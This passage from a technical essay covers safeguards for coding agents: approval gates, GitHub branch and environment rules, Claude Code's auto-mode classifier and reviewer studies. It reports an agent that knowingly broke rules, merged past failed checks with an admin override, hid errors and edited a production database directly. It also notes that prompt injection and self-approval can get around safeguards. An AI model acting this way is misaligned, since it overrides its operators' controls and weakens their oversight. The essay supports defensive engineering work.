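*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results with four newer models. It compares agents without forecasts, agents that could ask for a forecast, and agents whose actions a forecast could block. The scores below, out of 100, are for office-style digital tasks.

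| Model | Safety: none, optional, blocking | Task completion: none, blocking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8, 73.4, 85.1 | 83.6, 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5, 70.1, 72.2 | 88.1, 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4, 62.5, 74.5 | 85.7, 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5, 75.1, 78.3 | 89.8, 85.2 |

Blocking made all four models safer on these tasks, though not consistently in a second test with household tasks. It's doubtful that foresight was the reason. Replacing the forecasts for Qwen with irrelevant text raised safety by another 3.5 points and lowered task completion by 10.5 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from interrupting the agent. Forecasts also became less reliable for later steps.

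*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores whether an agent could reverse an action. The system looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the call, scores the sequence by its weakest step and gives any external side effect a zero. It blocks calls that score below 0.8. Task reward improved in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and subject area, and the strongest model did worse in all three areas. Kang, Cho and colleagues point out that reward doesn't directly measure prevented harm. A rule that blocks every external effect would also stop an agent from sending an email a customer asked for.

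Simpler checks take fewer resources, but they test whether a command is valid and don't estimate its reach. A valid command can still trigger a thousand emails. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) reports catching 95.8 per cent of invalid shell commands without running them, while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of valid ones.

In *AI in SRE*, Google engineers Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe a system, already in use, that assesses the risk of every action an agent proposes in production, considering current deployments, open incidents and the time of day. For example, taking a group of machines out of service may be safe at night but dangerous at peak load. Agents send their requests to a gateway called Actus, which does a dry run and checks for conflicting actions. If the risk is too high for the agent to act alone, Actus passes the request to an engineer. Engineers can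 also pause all agents' actions with a "Red Button".

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI-generated hypotheses shortened the time to mitigate incidents by 10 per cent, but give no figures for harmful actions that Actus stopped. Google can also require its own tools to support dry runs, which a shop can't require of a reseller's server.

A simulator may help where no test copy exists. *Gecko* (2026) lets an agent try a plan against tool responses generated by a language model, and *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) rebuilds an environment's rules from recorded traces. A simulator built from traces is likely to miss any reaction that the traces don't contain. *A Topology-Aware, Memory-Centric Architecture that Separates Root-Cause Derivation from Root-Cause Explanation* (2026) proposes, as future work, predicting a deployment's effects from the same dependency graph that engineers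 use to trace outages.

### Keeping the estimate cheap and current

In Zhao and colleagues' digital tasks, blocking forecasts raised the average number of tokens per task from about 135,000 to 850,000. Following edges in a stored graph needs no language model, so an agent can do that for every edit and run forecasts only for paths that reach customers, payments or an unknown node.

A stored graph goes out of date whenever someone adds a rule. Each edge should have the date the agent last checked it, and the agent should reread the edges with the largest expected losses just before it acts. The records may have changed too. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and Yao, 2026) describes a data snapshot that an agent has read as ready for release. A routine audit note and a failed validation both change the snapshot's version number, but only the failure makes the release unsafe. An agent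 that stops whenever the version changes will often stop unnecessarily, so it is better to check the original conditions again with the new values.

The agent should save its forecast before acting and compare it with what happens. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that compares an action's lasting effects with the approved ones before committing the changes. For example, it can catch an approved database update that also leaves an unapproved notification. In tests on 206 business tasks, it stopped every incorrect change and let every correct one through. However, it can only check effects inside the environment it controls.

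Krasnovsky also forecast whether an application would keep working when parts of it failed, and then checked the outcomes. The forecasts matched exactly in 17 of 21 groups of tests, and the largest error was 4.2 percentage points. Krasnovsky had to specify which calls each operation needed, because observing that two services communicate doesn't prove that a particular request caused the call.

Each comparison can correct the graph. An unexpected effect adds an edge, once the agent has ruled out coincidence. For a conditional edge that led to a reaction *s* times in *n* similar edits, a simple estimate of its probability is

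(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

After 3 reactions in 10 edits, the formula puts the chance of a reaction at one third. The estimate never reaches zero, so a few edits that trigger nothing can't remove an edge. The agent must also explicitly check whether expected effects failed to happen, because the models that Mishra and colleagues tested kept relying on a rule after someone had switched it off.

The agent can check its probabilities over many edits. If it gave 200 edits a 2 per cent chance each of an unwanted effect, about 4 should have had one. If 20 did, the graph is probably missing edges, and the agent should raise its estimate for unknown subscribers until someone finds them.

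## Holding an agent's changes back until a person approves

When an agent can't rule out a harmful effect, it can prepare the change and let someone else decide whether to apply it. An *approval gate* is a point where an automation waits until an authorised person lets it continue. A team can put a gate at several points between the agent's edit and the customer, but wherever the gate is, the edit may trigger some effects before the automation reaches it.

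| Position of the gate | What it holds back | What may already have happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the push | Every reaction to the commit | The agent has run commands directly, such as a database update |
| Before CI runs | The workflows on the agent's branch | Webhooks and installed apps have received the push, and a hosting company has built a preview |
| Before the merge | Changes to the main branch and whatever deploys from it | CI has run the agent's code with the workflows' credentials |
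| Before deployment | The new version | Other workflows have reacted to the merge, and colleagues have built on the change |
| Before a message leaves | The email or notification | The record has changed, and other automations have reacted to it |

In the kettle example, the agent corrected the price from 93 euros to 39, which triggered a discount email. Someone reviewing the merge would have seen one correct line and approved it. A person would have seen the false claim of 58 per cent off only if the email itself had needed approval just before it was sent.

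An approval gate has no effect on changes that don't pass through it. If a GitOps controller or a hosting company deploys straight from `main`, adding a reviewer to a GitHub deployment job won't delay the release, because the release doesn't use that job. The team then has to decide whether to approve the change before merging it.

### GitHub's rules for agents' workflow runs

In April 2025, GitHub began a preview in which events caused by Copilot, its coding agent, no longer started workflows automatically. GitHub reused its approval mechanism for forks, which are copies of a repository that outsiders can edit. GitHub marks the run `action_required` before any job starts, and someone with write access can approve it from the pull request. If nobody approves the run within 30 days, GitHub deletes it.

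The main reason to hold an agent's changes for approval is to protect secrets. A workflow that runs `./test.sh` gives that script whatever credentials the job has, so an agent that edits the script can use them, either by mistake or because it followed a malicious instruction in a web page.

In March 2026, GitHub began letting administrators skip the approval because waiting for a person delays an agent in finding out whether its tests pass. For example, an agent that needs five rounds of tests at six minutes each would finish in half an hour without approvals. If each round first waited 40 minutes for someone to approve it, the agent would take 3 hours and 50 minutes.

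GitHub warns in its settings documentation that skipping approval may let unreviewed code gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. Anyone who approves runs should look especially closely at changes under `.github/workflows`.

GitHub's June 2026 rule let people manually start workflows on pull requests that other workflows create with the built-in token. Workflows on Copilot's pull requests had already stopped starting automatically, so by default both kinds of pull request now wait for a person to approve the workflows with the same click.

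Whether a change waits for approval depends on the account that makes it, so an agent using a developer's token avoids the wait. An agent whose token has write permission for Actions could also approve its own waiting runs through the API. Agents therefore need separate accounts without that permission.

A separate account also lets administrators use a preview feature that GitHub (2026) announced in June. They can list which people, apps and agents may start workflows, and through which events. GitHub checks the list before each run, so an agent can't bypass it by editing a workflow file. An administrator can let an agent push code without letting it start workflows. According to GitHub's *Workflow execution protections*, a trial mode shows what a rule would block before anyone enforces it. This mode is worth using because a rule that is too strict can stop legitimate releases.

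In July, GitHub (2026) announced another approval gate, for public repositories only. It holds runs it identifies as potentially malicious until someone with write access approves them in a signed-in web session, so a stolen API token isn't enough to release them. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) notes that GitHub hasn't disclosed its detection signals or expected rate of false alarms. The hold is meant to stop attackers with stolen credentials, and there is little reason to expect it to catch an agent's mistakes.

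### Protected branches and who counts as a reviewer

A protected branch accepts a change only if it meets conditions that an administrator has set, such as passing tests and a minimum number of approvals. If Blended Labs had required a pull request, the agent in the June Flux incident couldn't have pushed its deletion straight to the branch that Flux watched.

Some agents have built-in limits. According to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*, Copilot can push only to branches whose names begin with `copilot/`. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* adds that Copilot doesn't automatically create or merge a pull request when it finishes. But these limits don't apply to other agents a team may use. Charlie Labs, which makes a competing agent, advises customers to set the rule on the branch, because GitHub enforces it and Charlie Labs' agent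 can't bypass it.

The consultancy ConSol recommends setting the branch rule to discard old approvals when new commits arrive and to require an approval from someone other than the last person to push. Otherwise an agent could get a harmless version approved and then add to it. ConSol also recommends turning off the setting that lets workflows create and approve pull requests. With that setting on, a release workflow could open a pull request for a changelog, approve it and merge it without anyone reading it.

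GitHub tries to ensure that the person who gave Copilot a task isn't the only one to review the work. According to GitHub, that person's approval doesn't count towards the required number. GitHub also attributes pull requests from scheduled tasks to whoever created the automation, and that person can't approve them, according to *About Copilot automations*. (Other people, including administrators, can't see these automations in advance, so they are among the triggers that an agent won't find in any file.) For pull requests from Copilot's Microsoft Teams integration, GitHub (2026) lets administrators require one more approval than usual.

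Since September 2026, Copilot's approval can count towards the number of approvals a pull request needs, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting that allows this is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths. A week earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent. Teams that want a person to approve every agent's change should leave the approval setting off, and those that turn it on should at least exclude workflow files and deployment manifests.

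Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* reproduces GitHub's published figures for these reviews. Depending on the price tier, Copilot's reviewers found 57 to 67 per cent of real issues, and 69 to 75 per cent of the issues they reported were real. GitHub counted only real issues that Copilot, other agents or people had found, so the total leaves out bugs that nobody noticed, and the true share found is probably lower. These are useful results for a first reading of the code, but they don't measure whether a reviewer can tell which automations a merge will trigger elsewhere.

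### Deployment environments and separate credentials

On GitHub, an *environment* is a named target for deployments, such as `production`, with its own secrets and rules. When a job refers to an environment, GitHub applies the rules before the job starts. An environment can have up to six people or teams as required reviewers, and only one of them has to approve the job. A required reviewer who starts a deployment can also approve it, unless an administrator turns on an option to prevent this, which GitHub added in October 2023 (GitHub, *Actions*, 2023).

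An environment can also keep production credentials away from tests. A job that uses the environment receives its secrets only after the rules have been met, so tests on an agent's branch never have the production password. Robert, who writes a French blog on software operations, recommends giving no secrets to outside pull requests, only test secrets to branches, and production secrets only to approved jobs.

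According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, private repositories need GitHub Enterprise to use required reviewers, although the cheaper Pro and Team plans include environments with their own secrets and restrictions on which branches can deploy. A small company can get a similar result without Enterprise by deploying only from a protected `release` branch. An agent's work can then collect on `main` until a person merges it into `release`.

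Adding an environment to one job does not change the other automations. In the repository with three workflows described earlier, `Infra` applies a network change after a merge, and `Announce` posts "Network updated" to customers whenever `Infra` finishes. If an administrator adds an environment with a required reviewer to the `apply` job, the network change waits for approval. But if the reviewer rejects it, `Infra` ends in failure, and `Announce` still posts "Network updated" even though the change was not applied.

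### Declared outputs and suggested edits

GitHub Agentic Workflows, a public preview, let a team describe a task in ordinary language for a coding agent to carry out in CI. The file begins with settings that list what the agent may change. In an example from GitHub, an agent writes a daily status report, and the important lines are these:

```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
  pull-requests: read
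  copilot-requests: write
safe-outputs:
  create-issue:
```

The agent can read the repository, but the only change it can request is a new issue. A separate check scans each request for suspicious or unsafe content before it is carried out. Sensitive credentials stay in later jobs that the agent can't access. If a malicious comment persuades the agent to try to push code, the push fails because it isn't a declared output.

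Declared outputs need no person on duty, so they suit overnight work. They limit the kinds of changes an agent can make, but not the consequences of those changes. If the shop's support team emails customers whenever a particular label appears on an issue, an agent allowed to add labels can still cause those emails. The list of outputs is therefore a good starting point for an agent or reviewer tracing what a workflow can set off.

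GitHub (2026) has also added a form of approval for agents' edits to issues. The agent rates its confidence in each edit as high, medium or low. High-confidence edits apply at once, while the others wait as suggestions for a person to accept or decline. Administrators can change the threshold. Confidence is the wrong measure for a label that triggers a deployment, because an agent may be highly confident that the label is correct without knowing what it will set off. GitHub calls the feature "a workflow convenience, not a security control", since an agent with permission to edit issues can make the change directly.

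### Claude Code and GitLab

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, applies its approval step before a command runs, usually on the developer's own machine. It used to ask the developer about most commands. Since August 2026, new sessions on many plans have started in "auto mode", in which a second model, the classifier, decides whether to allow riskier commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to allow a command. After three blocked commands in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person.

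By default, auto mode blocks pushes to `main` and production deployments but allows pushes to the branch the agent is working on. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it depends on the branch's name. If a push to any branch starts a preview build that migrates the production database, auto mode may allow the push and the damage it causes.

On GitLab, a push from an account with the right access normally starts a pipeline at once, and approval steps come later in the pipeline. A job marked `when: manual` waits until someone starts it. Unless the job is also set to block the pipeline, GitLab continues to the later stages and can report that the pipeline passed. Paid plans add protected environments, which limit who can deploy and can require approvals. GitLab can also restrict a secret to pipelines on protected branches, so an agent can get its test results immediately without receiving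 the production password.

| | Copilot on GitHub | Claude Code on a developer's machine | An agent's account on GitLab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push to `main` | Not allowed | Blocked in auto mode | Depends on the branch's protection |
| CI on its own branch | Waits for a person, by default | Starts at once, under the developer's name | Starts at once |
| Production secrets | Behind an environment, if the team sets one up | The same | On protected branches only, if the team marks them so |

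Copilot's default is the most cautious about CI and gives the slowest feedback. GitLab's arrangement is better for an agent that must run its tests many times, provided someone has marked the right secrets.

### Holding messages and releases

An agent's edit to a customer record can trigger an automated email without a commit or a merge, so approval steps for code changes don't stop it. The approval step has to be in the automation that sends the email. That automation can save each message with the status "waiting", and an employee can check the number of recipients and a few samples before releasing the batch.

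Limiting how many messages go out per hour works better than holding every message or only large batches. Holding every message would delay password resets, which customers need immediately. Holding only large batches would miss many bulk edits, which often produce thousands of separate messages, each to one person. If the country-name correction described earlier sets off 3,600 emails and the shop holds everything after the first 50 in an hour, 3,550 wait for a person to check why so many customers appear to have moved. Before releasing them, the software should check each record again, in case someone has corrected it in the meantime.

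A simple form of approval needs no new software. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer, Kai, lets the agent work without approvals on all of Kai's own code. When the agent reviews a colleague's pull request, Kai switches back to manual approval and checks each comment before it is posted. This division is sensible because Kai can correct code later but can't take back a comment that a colleague has already read.

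Publishing software is another kind of outgoing message, because other companies may install a new version within minutes. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, lets maintainers stage new versions and publish them only after a person confirms with two-factor authentication. Releasebot's copy of GitHub's notes describes a November 2026 change that lets one confirmation cover a whole batch. The confirmation applies only to the packages and versions that the person saw, so an agent can't add another to the batch afterwards.

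*Feature flags* separate deployment from release, so an agent's code can reach production quickly while a person still decides when it affects customers. A flag is a setting that the program reads while it runs. The shop can deploy an agent's new discount calculator with its flag off, so that customers still get the old one. A manager can later turn the flag on for 1 per cent of orders and, if the totals look wrong, turn it off in seconds without a new deployment.

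Flags hold back only the code behind them. A database migration takes effect when it runs, whatever the flag's value. Ten independent on/off flags also create 1,024 possible versions of the program, more than a team is likely to test. If the agent has permission to change flags, it can release its own work. When the flags are stored in a file in the repository, changing one also requires a commit, which can trigger other automations.

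### Sixty-four incidents in one project

Teams often write their gates as instructions, such as "never push to main". *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes how poorly such instructions worked during the development of Zabriskie, an app for live music fans. Meiklejohn was building it with several coding agents and no other developers. About two weeks in, Meiklejohn began requiring the agent to record every mistake in a database, which held 64 incidents by 3 April 2026.

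| Type of failure | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
| Shipped without testing | 31 |
| Knew the rule and broke it anyway | 19 |
| Hid or swallowed an error | 13 |
| Didn't consider how users would experience the change | 11 |
| Didn't check an assumption | 9 |

The numbers add up to more than 64 because an incident can have more than one label. Many of the failures followed a message that something was broken in production. The agent then pushed directly to `main` instead of opening a pull request, merged before tests had finished, and used the `--admin` option to merge despite failed checks. When Meiklejohn asked afterwards, the agent could name the rule it had broken and explain why the rule existed.

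On 2 April, a concert had started but the app still listed it as scheduled. The agent took the production database's address from the deployment tool and changed the concert's status directly, although it had been told several times to make database changes through migrations. No approval step on the repository could have stopped this, because the agent made no commit. The direct edit also removed the only live case that could have shown whether the agent's code fix worked.

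Meiklejohn then asked for safeguards, and the agent promised in writing to check its queries against real data. When Meiklejohn objected, the agent added a similar sentence to its instruction file. Meiklejohn recorded this as another incident. The safeguards that worked were mechanical. They included a hook (a script that runs before each of the agent's commands) that blocks direct database writes, and a CI check that rejects incomplete pull requests. By April, 56 safeguards were running. Meiklejohn reports that some kinds of failure became less common but gives no rates.

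This is one developer's record of one project, and the agent itself wrote the entries. An incident log also can't show how often written rules work, because an agent that follows a rule creates no incident. But this log records 19 cases in which the agent knew a rule and broke it, which is enough reason not to rely on a written rule where a mistake would be serious.

Giving the agent its own account, without permission to override the branch's rules, is a simpler way than a hook to stop it from merging despite failed checks. The `--admin` flag works only for accounts with that permission. On a one-person project, the agent usually has it because it uses the owner's account. With a separate, ordinary account, the same command would have failed.

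Mechanical gates can also delay fixes. During the concert on the evening of 3 April, a fix for another fault in the same feature had passed its tests but was still waiting for someone to merge it.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

People may approve an agent's changes without reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests to run a command; an earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93 per cent. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too.

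Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The share was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

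The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone. On this evidence, asking a person about every command adds almost nothing to an automatic check.

Anthropic sells the product that did well, and the testers had less at stake than developers working on their own systems. Anthropic also reviewed real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

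It also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole task, but only 3 per cent of single commands. Part of the difference may be that people reject plans because they want something else, not because the plans are dangerous, but they are clearly reading them. Comparable figures for deployments and workflow runs are hard to find, but a team that asks for one decision on a release will probably get more attention than one that asks for 50 approvals along the way.

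Soualhi and Suleiman found no outside review for roughly half of the agents' merged pull requests that changed both an application and its deployment files. Requiring one approval would help those repositories more than any refinement of the approval screen.

### What a reviewer can't see in a diff

An attentive reviewer can still approve the wrong thing, because a diff shows which lines change and not what the change will start. Adding reviewers doesn't solve this. If three people each had an independent 13.6 per cent chance of catching a dangerous change, together they would catch about 35 per cent:

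1 − (1 − 0.136)³ ≈ 0.35

But three people who read the same diff aren't independent reviewers. If the email automation is in another system, the diff won't show it, and all three will miss it.

Automatic reviewers can make a similar mistake about consent. In a test on 52 real commands that went beyond what users wanted, Claude Code's classifier allowed 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

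The request for approval should therefore include the expected effects. For the kettle, it might read:

> Merging this change lowers one price from 93 to 39 euros. The new price goes to the product database, which emails 3,000 customers about a 58 per cent discount and notifies the reseller. The reseller's reaction is unknown.

Given a list of a change's effects, a shop manager who can't read code could turn the change down in ten seconds. An ordinary program should write the list from the stored triggering graph, because an agent that has overlooked an automation will also leave it out of its own summary. The approval should lapse if the commit or the list changes. GitHub can discard an approval when new commits arrive, but this doesn't cover an email rule that someone adds to the shop's platform overnight, because adding the rule creates no commit.

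### Running tests freely and gating deployment

A common compromise is to let an agent's tests run at once without secrets and to require a person's approval only for deployment. The agent gets quick feedback, and people make fewer decisions, each about something that matters. On GitHub, it takes two workflow files:

```yaml
# .github/workflows/test.yml
name: Test
on:
  pull_request:
permissions:
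  contents: read
jobs:
  test:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v5
      - run: ./test.sh
```

```yaml
# .github/workflows/deploy.yml
name: Deploy
on:
  push:
    branches: [main]
permissions:
  contents: read
jobs:
  deploy:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    environment: production
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v5
      - run: ./deploy.sh
        env:
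          DEPLOY_KEY: ${{ secrets.DEPLOY_KEY }}
```

The production key has to be stored only in the `production` environment. If a copy remains among the repository's general secrets, a workflow on any branch can request it, and an agent that can push workflow files could add such a workflow. GitHub requires a separate permission to change workflow files, and the agent's token should not have it. The agent can still edit `test.sh`, but the only credential that script could misuse is a read-only token.

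Even a test that has no access to secrets can do harm if the machine it runs on can reach the company's internal network, or if the script sends private source code to an outside address. The tests should therefore run on a temporary machine with limited network access. Webhooks and apps that react to the push still run, because this arrangement controls only the team's own workflows.

Under those conditions, the compromise is a better default for most teams than approving every run. It also avoids the slow feedback, since the five rounds of tests in the earlier example take 30 minutes again. It works least well when the most useful test needs a secret. For example, previewing an infrastructure change requires reading the real network, and the credential for that may also expose passwords in Terraform's records.

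The team can instead make the preview after the merge, from code that a person has already reviewed. `Infra` does this if its `apply` job has a required reviewer, because the `plan` job runs first and the reviewer reads the plan before approving. The `apply` job should then use that saved plan. If it makes a new one, a change that someone else made in the meantime could take effect under the same approval.
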